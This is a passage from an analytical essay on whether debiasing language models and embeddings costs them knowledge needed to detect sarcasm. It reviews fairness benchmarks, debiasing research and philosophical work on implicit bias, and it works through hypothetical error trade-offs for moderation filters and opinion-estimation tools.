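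They divide tests of fairness into three kinds. A descriptive test covers facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. A normative test requires a value judgment, such as which of two insults is more harmful. A correlation test measures associations without specifying whether the answer should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. One such test compares how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as".

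The stereotype score used for BiasEdit and BiasUnlearn seems to be a correlation test. A model may assign a high probability to "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" because it treats the claim as true or because people often write such things. The score counts both cases as bias, so it can't distinguish endorsing a stereotype from knowing about it.

Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, 2,000 for each of eight topics. Four topics are descriptive and four normative. For half of the questions on each topic, the right answer is one of two groups. For the other half, the right answer is that the groups don't differ. The researchers score the results with two measures:

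DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

For questions where the groups differ, A counts the answers that name the right group, B those that name the wrong one, and C those that say there is no difference. D and E count the answers that name either group when there is no difference. DiffAware therefore measures how often the model correctly identifies real differences, and CtxtAware falls when the model reports differences that do not exist. A model that guessed at random would score one third on both.

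Here is an invented example of a model answering 2,000 questions with and without an instruction to avoid bias.

| | No instruction | Told to avoid bias |
|---|---|---|
| A: names the right group | 600 | 300 |
| B: names the wrong group | 100 | 50 |
| C: wrongly denies a difference | 300 | 650 |
| D + E: invents a difference | 200 | 50 |
| DiffAware | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| CtxtAware | 0.75 | 0.86 |

With the instruction, this model is more reliable when it names a group, but it misses half the differences it used to recognise. A developer who measured only how often the model invents differences would see the improvement and miss this loss.

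The experiments covered ten models from late 2024. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on popular fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. The gap may be because most older tests reward treating all groups alike. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks the researchers reviewed, 32 were based on that approach.

Wang and colleagues then tried four debiasing prompts, such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes", on three of the larger models. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, and fell most on the normative questions. Some models also reversed correct answers to factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer, with the prompt, that neither sex was.

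The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum from persecution. The researchers suspect that the prompt made models reluctant to deny asylum to both groups, so the models more often chose one.

More capable models, as measured by MMLU, were better at avoiding invented differences (CtxtAware) but no better at recognising real ones (DiffAware). Wang and colleagues suggest that DiffAware depends more on alignment training than on general ability. Much stronger models have appeared since, and developers may have changed their training methods. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware scores but lowered CtxtAware scores.

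Reasonable people disagree about some of the normative questions, such as whether there should be a greater effort to hire more members of a particular group. A lower score on these questions may reflect a different political view rather than a loss of knowledge. The factual questions avoid this problem, and debiasing prompts generally lowered scores on them too.

### Associations that survive removal

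A method that leaves recognition intact may have succeeded in separating knowledge from prejudice, or it may have removed very little. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found evidence of the second in two early methods for debiasing word embeddings. Both methods defined a word's gender bias as its position along a line from "she" to "he":

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

One method set this value to zero for words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". The embedding for "nurse" was then no closer to "she" than to "he". But it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", because the method had shifted those words in the same way.

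To measure how much information remained, the researchers took the 5,000 words with the strongest original bias. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to tell male-associated words from female-associated ones, then tested it on the rest, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was 98.3% accurate with the original embeddings and 88.9% accurate with the debiased ones. It was 96.5% accurate after debiasing with the other method.

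This shows that a sarcasm classifier could use the remaining information, not that it would. Gonen and Goldberg were worried about unfair decisions, such as those made by a program that screens job applications and learns to favor men through indirect clues. For someone worried about recognizing sarcasm, the same result is mildly comforting, because a model could still use the stereotypes that survive debiasing to interpret a joke.

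Newer research on large language models has reached similar conclusions. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several prompts meant to reduce bias, and none consistently stopped a model's existing biases from carrying over into its answers. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) reports that further training on debiased text had inconsistent effects, and that much of the apparent improvement may have come from the further training itself rather than the debiasing. A study without a comparison model trained on ordinary text could easily mistake the effect of further training for an effect of debiasing.

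BiasUnlearn may remove more than these methods do. Liu and colleagues trained with it on one set of sentence pairs, and stereotype scores also moved close to 50% on a different set. However, they did not check, as Gonen and Goldberg had, whether a classifier could still recover the stereotypes from the model's internal representations.

### Does learning about stereotypes help?

Another way to test whether knowledge of stereotypes is useful is to teach it to a model. In *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection*, Tomar, Murthy and Bhattacharyya (2025) had three annotators label 5,012 sentences separately for stereotypes and for bias. The researchers count "Asians are good at Math" as a stereotype and define bias as unfairly favouring or opposing a group.

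They trained six models to detect bias alone, then trained the same models to detect both, with a shared network and a separate output for each. The table gives the macro-F1 for bias detection.

| Model | Bias only | Bias and stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| ALBERT | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| BERT | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 74.1% | 73.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.0% | 75.6% |

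Five of the six models improved, four of them by a statistically significant amount. A bias-only model missed, for example, the sentence "Blacks don't get into nature very much", which contains no insult or angry word. To check whether any second task would help, the researchers also paired bias detection with sentiment analysis, but this did not bring similar benefits.

The extra labels came from the same people who judged bias, so part of the gain could come from the models learning those annotators' habits. Still, the models in Tomar and colleagues' experiment learned to recognise stereotypes as stereotypes, which doesn't involve treating them as true. This fits Nimase and Hong's weaker claim, about representing prejudices, better than their stronger one.

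### How far do these results apply to sarcasm?

Some papers on sarcasm use the word "debiasing" for a problem other than social stereotypes. *Debiasing Multimodal Sarcasm Detection with Contrastive Learning* (2023) tries to stop models from relying on individual words that happened to accompany sarcasm in the training data. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025) has a similar aim, and one of its examples happens to involve social knowledge. The example is a picture captioned "nothing says equality like discrimination". When the researchers hid the words "equality" and "discrimination" and part of the image, the model's predicted probability of sarcasm rose from 79% to 99%.

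The model evidently needed only the phrase "nothing says X like Y" to recognize the sarcasm, without any knowledge of discrimination. This is a single example from the training set, but it fits the earlier finding that many sarcastic remarks about social matters don't depend on a stereotype. Debiasing should do little harm to a model's ability to recognize such remarks.

The joke about honest politicians is more vulnerable. In the earlier formula for sarcastic praise, a 90% chance that the speaker disapproves of politicians gave a 78% chance of sarcasm. Suppose a debiasing method makes the model assign equal probability to "Politicians are honest" and "Politicians are dishonest", and this lowers its estimate of disapproval to 50%. The chance of sarcasm then drops to 29%, and the model takes the joke as sincere praise. It is unknown whether editing sentence probabilities would change the estimate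 this much.

The toxicity results suggest that any loss would occur mostly in such hard cases, as it did in Longpre and colleagues' tests. But the comparison is loose, because toxic posts often contain offensive words, while sarcasm is often worded politely. A toxicity filter would also delete many sarcastic insults, so a model trained on the filtered data might get worse at sarcasm because that data contained fewer examples of it, not because the model had learned fewer stereotypes.

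Wang and colleagues' results are closer to the problem in one respect, because their questions require knowledge about groups. The results also suggest an easily avoided mistake, which is adding a general instruction to be unbiased to a sarcasm detection prompt. The instruction might make the model ignore a stereotype that the speaker is mocking. It might also reduce false alarms on sincere posts by feminists, for example, but nobody seems to have measured either effect.

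A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could apply BiasUnlearn to a model that is already good at detecting sarcasm, then compare its answers before and after on three sets of texts:

- sarcastic remarks that depend on a stereotype, such as the joke about politicians
- sarcastic remarks about the same groups that don't, such as "What a smart professor" after a dim comment
- sincere remarks about the same groups

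If recognition fell only in the first set, the model had been using the stereotype. If it fell equally in the first two, the method had probably damaged the model more generally. The third set would show whether debiasing reduced false alarms. About 300 texts in each set would give the researchers a good chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%. They should also ask the model how many people hold each stereotype, because a model that still estimates this accurately but misses the jokes has kept the knowledge and stopped using it.

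## Should developers remove these associations, keep them, or limit their use?

The best policy depends on what the software does with its labels. A filter that deletes posts can silence people, which is a good reason to keep some group associations out of its decisions, even if it then misses more sarcasm. Developers can leave more of these associations in a tool that only counts opinions, provided they measure its errors for each group separately.

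### The case for removal

Associations can affect decisions that nobody meant them to affect. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical search for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, where 127 students have nearly identical web pages. Embeddings can help a search engine relate "graduate research assistant" to "PhD student", but they also place computing terms closer to "John" than to "Mary". If two pages differ only in those names, the search engine will rank John's higher, making Mary harder to find in a field that already has few women.

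Bolukbasi and colleagues used one of the two early debiasing methods that Gonen and Goldberg later found to leave much gender information behind. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies stereotypical before debiasing and 6% after. Scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed. Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that an association between men and programming might be a useful statistic in special cases, but they advise developers to "err on the side of neutrality" because software can amplify a bias as well as reflect it.

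The search example is persuasive because gender has no legitimate role in finding a student. A stereotype about politicians does have a role in understanding the joke about honest politicians, so a developer who wants to remove it should be able to say what harm that would prevent. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that researchers often can't say what harm they are trying to prevent. They distinguished allocational harm, in which a system distributes jobs, credit or other resources unfairly, from representational harm, in which it demeans a group or fails to recognise that the group exists. Thirty of the papers mentioned allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

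Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. "The filter deletes sincere posts by feminists, which shuts them out of discussions" meets this standard, but "The model associates feminists with mockery" doesn't. They also argue that representational harm matters in its own right. A published chart that wrongly shows that feminists are mostly joking could be harmful even if nobody loses a job or a post because of it.

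### The case for keeping them

A model learns prejudices and ordinary facts in the same way, so it is hard to delete only the prejudices. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, measured how strongly embeddings associate a word w with one set of words A rather than another set B:

s(w, A, B) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

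Here "cos" is the similarity in direction between two embeddings. If "rose" had an average similarity of 0.3 to pleasant words and 0.1 to unpleasant ones, it would score 0.2. Flowers scored higher than insects, and European-American names scored higher than African-American ones, which means the embeddings link them more strongly with pleasant words. The embeddings also contain accurate statistics. The more strongly an occupation's name was associated with female words, the more women worked in that occupation in the United States, with a correlation of 0.90.

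The researchers describe AI as perception followed by action. They object that debiasing distorts the perception instead of correcting the action, and argue that "awareness is better than blindness". Occupational stereotypes would do harm in software that assesses job applicants, but a historian needs them to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work. Societies also disagree about what counts as prejudice and change their minds over time, so no list of associations to delete would stay correct.

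When Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan write that bias is "identical to meaning", they use "bias" for any regularity a model learns and reserve "prejudice" for the harmful ones. Their argument therefore implies that a model has to learn regularities, not that it has to treat people unfairly, so it supports Nimase and Hong less than it seems to. They also predict that removing prejudice from embeddings will necessarily reduce accuracy, which is too strong because some debiasing methods cause little measured loss. The title of the published version, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, no longer includes the word "necessarily".

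To limit the harm from these associations, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues suggest choosing training text with as little prejudice as possible and giving AI systems something like a person's ability to follow an explicit rule against acting on a prejudice. As an example of the harm, they describe a simple tool that rates film reviews by adding up how positive each word is. It would give a review a higher score if the actors had European-American names.

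### Keeping the knowledge but limiting its use

A sarcasm classifier that follows such a rule would need at least three things:

1. **A decision about relevance.** The developer might allow a stereotype about politicians to count when someone praises politicians, but not a stereotype about the person who wrote the post.
2. **A system that enforces the decision.** For example, one step could list the opinions that a remark may be echoing, and another could choose the label without access to the writer's name, photo or profile.
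3. **A test.** The developer could run identity swaps on both sincere and sarcastic posts to check whether the writer's group still changes the label.

The second requirement is the hardest to meet. Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias*, calls one obstacle the "Proxy Problem". A program without access to people's race can use their postcodes instead and discriminate in much the same way. Similarly, a sarcasm classifier without a writer's profile could infer the writer's group from dialect, slang or emoji. Blocking these clues may reduce accuracy, because a slang word can also be a sign of irony.

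Developers may also have no rule to switch off. Johnson describes a program that predicts whether someone is good with computers by checking whether most of the people closest to them in age are. If most of the older people in its data are bad with computers, the program will predict that a 70-year-old is too, even though it contains no rule about old people.

A large language model can follow a written rule but may apply it too broadly. When Wang and colleagues told models to avoid stereotypes, some began to deny real differences between groups. An instruction for sarcasm detection should therefore be narrower, such as "consider what people commonly say about the group in the text, but do not guess the writer's group". The identity swaps could help test whether models would follow it reliably.

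### Do people face the same choice?

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about human minds. *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (Gendler, 2011) begins with a dinner that the historian John Hope Franklin hosted at a Washington club in 1995. A woman there handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few black members, while nearly all its attendants were black. The woman's guess that Franklin was an attendant fitted those proportions, but it was wrong and insulting, and she had overlooked that the attendants wore uniforms.

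Ignoring proportions of this kind, known as base rates, is normally a mistake. Gendler gives the example of a pilot who identifies an attacking jet as Cambodian. He identifies 80% of jets correctly, but only 15% of the jets in the area are Cambodian and the rest are Vietnamese. Out of 100 jets, he would correctly identify 12 as Cambodian and mistake 17 Vietnamese jets for Cambodian ones, so the chance that the attacking jet is Cambodian is 12 / 29, or 41%. The formula for sarcastic praise uses the same reasoning, with the share of people who dislike politicians as the base rate.

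Gendler argues that people who reject racial stereotypes but live in a society structured by race either fail to take in some accurate background information, or take it in and spend mental effort restraining the associations that come with it. She concludes that such a society seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

Some of her evidence for the downsides of restraint comes from experiments in which white students talked to a black or a white experimenter, then named the ink colours of printed words. They did worse at naming the colours after talking to a black experimenter, especially if they had shown stronger negative associations on the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words and faces into pairs of categories. The test is controversial. Daily Nous' *Reconsidering Implicit Bias* (2017) reports the criticism that a score of zero, which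 is supposed to mean neutrality, doesn't correspond to neutral behaviour.

Puddifoot (2017), in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, replies that even an accurate stereotype often makes people's judgments less accurate. In one experiment she cites, 75% of viewers called a filmed shove violent when a black man shoved a white man, compared with 17% when the roles were reversed. In another, viewers who thought a woman was a librarian were more likely to remember her glasses, and those who thought she was a waitress were more likely to remember her beer.

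Puddifoot accepts that a stereotype can help when someone knows nothing else about a person. But people usually know more, and the stereotype then distorts how they interpret and remember that information. A recruiter who reads anonymous CVs may therefore be fairer and more accurate. The recruiter can still use the knowledge that women are underrepresented in science to understand the obstacles a candidate may have faced.

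Madva argues in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias* that Gendler overlooks another option: people should aim to recall stereotypes when they are relevant and ignore them otherwise. In Madva's view, people need to know stereotypes to recognise discrimination, but this knowledge causes trouble mainly when it comes to mind too easily. Madva thinks people can learn to control when they use it, for example by planning how to respond to a specific situation. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* instead proposes changing one's surroundings so that they don't trigger the association.

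### Which arguments apply to a classifier?

Suppressing an association can tire or distract a person, but it doesn't affect a classifier this way, and an extra processing step takes only a little computing time. Gendler also argues that people perform worse when reminded of a negative stereotype about their own group, which has no obvious equivalent in software that sorts posts.

If one group's posts are sarcastic more often, a classifier that doesn't use this difference in base rates may lose some accuracy. The developer then has to choose between accuracy and equal treatment. Gendler argues that people face a similar choice.

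Puddifoot's reply only partly applies to classifiers, because her evidence is about human memory and perception. A program that applied Bayes' rule to correct probabilities would combine the base rate with the details of a post without distorting either. But real classifiers learn shortcuts, and if the word "feminist" predicts the gold label well enough in training, a classifier may learn too little from the rest of the sentence. The models in Kim and colleagues' study resemble the people who watched the shove, because they judged the same joke differently when the speaker and listener swapped identities.

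Madva's solution is easier for software in one respect, because a developer can withhold a person's gender from a classifier, while people can't choose to temporarily forget a colleague's gender. But unlike people, a simple classifier has no way to correct itself.

### A filter that removes posts

If a platform uses a sarcasm classifier to delete sarcastic insults, any insult the classifier misses stays online, where its target has to read it but can report it. When the classifier mistakes a sincere post for a sarcastic insult, the platform deletes the post, and the writer may have to appeal or give up.

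In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 1,000 are about feminism, and half of those are sarcastic insults because many of the platform's users enjoy mocking feminists. The developer compares two versions of the filter, one of which has learned to associate feminism with mockery.

| | Without the association | With the association |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism: insults missed (of 500) | 250 | 50 |
| Feminism: sincere posts deleted (of 500) | 25 | 150 |
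| Other topics: insults missed (of 900) | 320 | 320 |
| Other topics: sincere posts deleted (of 8,100) | 405 | 405 |
| Overall accuracy | 90.0% | 90.75% |

The association makes the filter more accurate overall, but the filter now deletes 30% of sincere posts about feminism, up from 5%. This problem is hard to see in the overall false-alarm rate, which rises only from 5% to 6.5%.

Accuracy counts every error equally, but a developer can give some errors more weight than others. The association prevents 200 misses and adds 125 false alarms, so it does more harm than good if a wrongful deletion is more than 200 / 125 = 1.6 times as bad as a missed insult. Both kinds of error may harm feminists, because they are also the targets of many of the missed insults. This is a good reason to follow another of Blodgett and colleagues' recommendations and learn from the experience of the people affected.

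The same comparison of costs can set the threshold for deleting a post. If p is the probability that the post is a sarcastic insult, deleting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it online has an expected cost of p × M, where M is the cost of a miss. The filter should delete the post only if:

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the threshold for labeling a post sarcastic is 0.75. How much evidence a decision requires depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong, an issue philosophers call "inductive risk." In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson interprets disputes about the fairness of software that predicts reoffending in the same way. However, a higher threshold doesn't remove the skew if the classifier overestimates the probability that sincere posts about feminism are sarcastic. The developer could reduce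 the skew by using the version without the association and accepting its lower score.

The harms from missed sarcasm and false alarms are reversed in a filter that deletes hateful posts but spares ironic ones. If the filter misses the sarcasm in Tom's remark that women can't code, it deletes a joke against sexists. If it wrongly detects sarcasm, it leaves a sincere sexist post online. Removing the stereotype could make the filter worse at protecting jokes like Tom's, so limiting the stereotype's use is more sensible. The filter should be able to recognise the sexist opinion Tom is echoing, but his gender shouldn't decide whether his post stays online. *HateBuffer* (2025) points out that reducing one of the two errors in hate-speech moderation often increases the other.

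### A tool that estimates public opinion

A mistake about one post matters much less if the software only counts posts, and a developer can correct the total without correcting any individual label. Suppose a government wants to know how many posts that praise its new environmental policy are sincere. If the classifier finds a share R of the sarcastic posts and wrongly flags a share A of the sincere ones, the true share of sarcasm s follows from the share it flags, q:

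s = (q − A) / (R − A)

The developer can estimate R, the share of sarcastic posts that the classifier flags, and A, the share of sincere posts that it wrongly flags, by having people label a sample of the posts, ideally with help from the writers. For example, if the classifier flags 27.5% of all posts, R is 50% and A is 5%, then s, the share of posts that are sarcastic, is (0.275 − 0.05) / (0.5 − 0.05), or 50%.

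This correction goes wrong if the error rates differ between groups and the developer uses the average. For example, 1,000 posts might appear to praise the policy, 200 of them by farmers. Half of the farmers' posts and 10% of the others are sarcastic. One version of the classifier has learned that farmers dislike environmental rules.

| | Without the association | With the association |
|---|---|---|
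| Farmers: sarcastic posts found (of 100) | 50 | 90 |
| Farmers: sincere posts flagged (of 100) | 5 | 40 |
| Others: sarcastic posts found (of 80) | 40 | 40 |
| Others: sincere posts flagged (of 720) | 36 | 36 |
| Overall accuracy | 86.9% | 87.4% |
| Estimated sincere praise, all posts (truth: 82%) | 82% | 82% |
| Estimated sincere praise, farmers (truth: 50%) | 50% | 11% |

The estimates in the last two rows use the average error rates. The association makes the classifier slightly more accurate and leaves the overall estimate exactly right, but the government would conclude that hardly any of the farmers meant their praise. It might then stop consulting farmers who support the policy.

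The developer can fix this without removing the association by using the second classifier's error rates for farmers. It flags 65% of farmers' posts, including 90% of the sarcastic ones and 40% of the sincere ones. The formula then gives (0.65 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 50%, the correct share of sarcastic posts. This correction doesn't help with a deletion filter, because a better estimate of the filter's error rate doesn't restore the posts it wrongly deleted.

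### Abstaining on hard cases

A classifier can also decline to answer and leave the decision to a person. In the version that *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes, the software withholds its prediction when its uncertainty, measured by entropy, reaches a chosen limit. For a probability p of sarcasm, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.29 when p is 0.95. With a limit of 0.8, the classifier would abstain whenever p was between about 0.24 and 0.76.

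Letting a classifier abstain when its confidence is low can widen the gap between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that abstention generally raises average accuracy, which can hide a growing difference between groups. For example, accuracy on the posts that a classifier still labels might rise from 90% to 97% for most users but stay at 70% for a small group, because the classifier makes its mistakes about that group with high confidence. Abstention worked better with models that were already equally accurate for every group, so developers who use it still need to fix the skew.

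Models are especially likely to make confident mistakes about sarcasm that involves prejudice. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model's confidence can be highest where people disagree most. If a filter sends only uncertain posts to human reviewers, they may never see satire or reclaimed slurs (insults that a group has adopted for itself). For example, a filter that rates Tom's remark 98% likely to be sexist won't send it for review. The paper recommends choosing posts for review with a signal that developers have checked against disagreement between human annotators.

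Human review also takes a lot of staff. *HateBuffer* cites a 2024 report by the social network X that software alone handled only 0.25% of the posts flagged for hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system in which AI chooses posts for people to review. With as many moderators as platforms report having, the system prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hateful posts, on average across six languages. More reviewers could prevent most of this exposure for less than the maximum regulatory fines.

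Platforms also have to decide whether a post stays online while it waits for review. If they hide posts that the classifier labels with low confidence, and this happens more often to one group, more of that group's posts will appear late or not at all. Leaving the posts online avoids this but exposes people to more insults. Reviewers also need to see the surrounding conversation, or they may make the same mistake about Tom's remark as the filter did.

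For the opinion tool, leaving out the uncertain posts could bias the estimate, since sarcastic posts are probably overrepresented among them. The developer could instead have people label a random sample of the uncertain posts. If the classifier abstains on 200 posts and people label 50 of them, each labelled post can count as four in the estimate.
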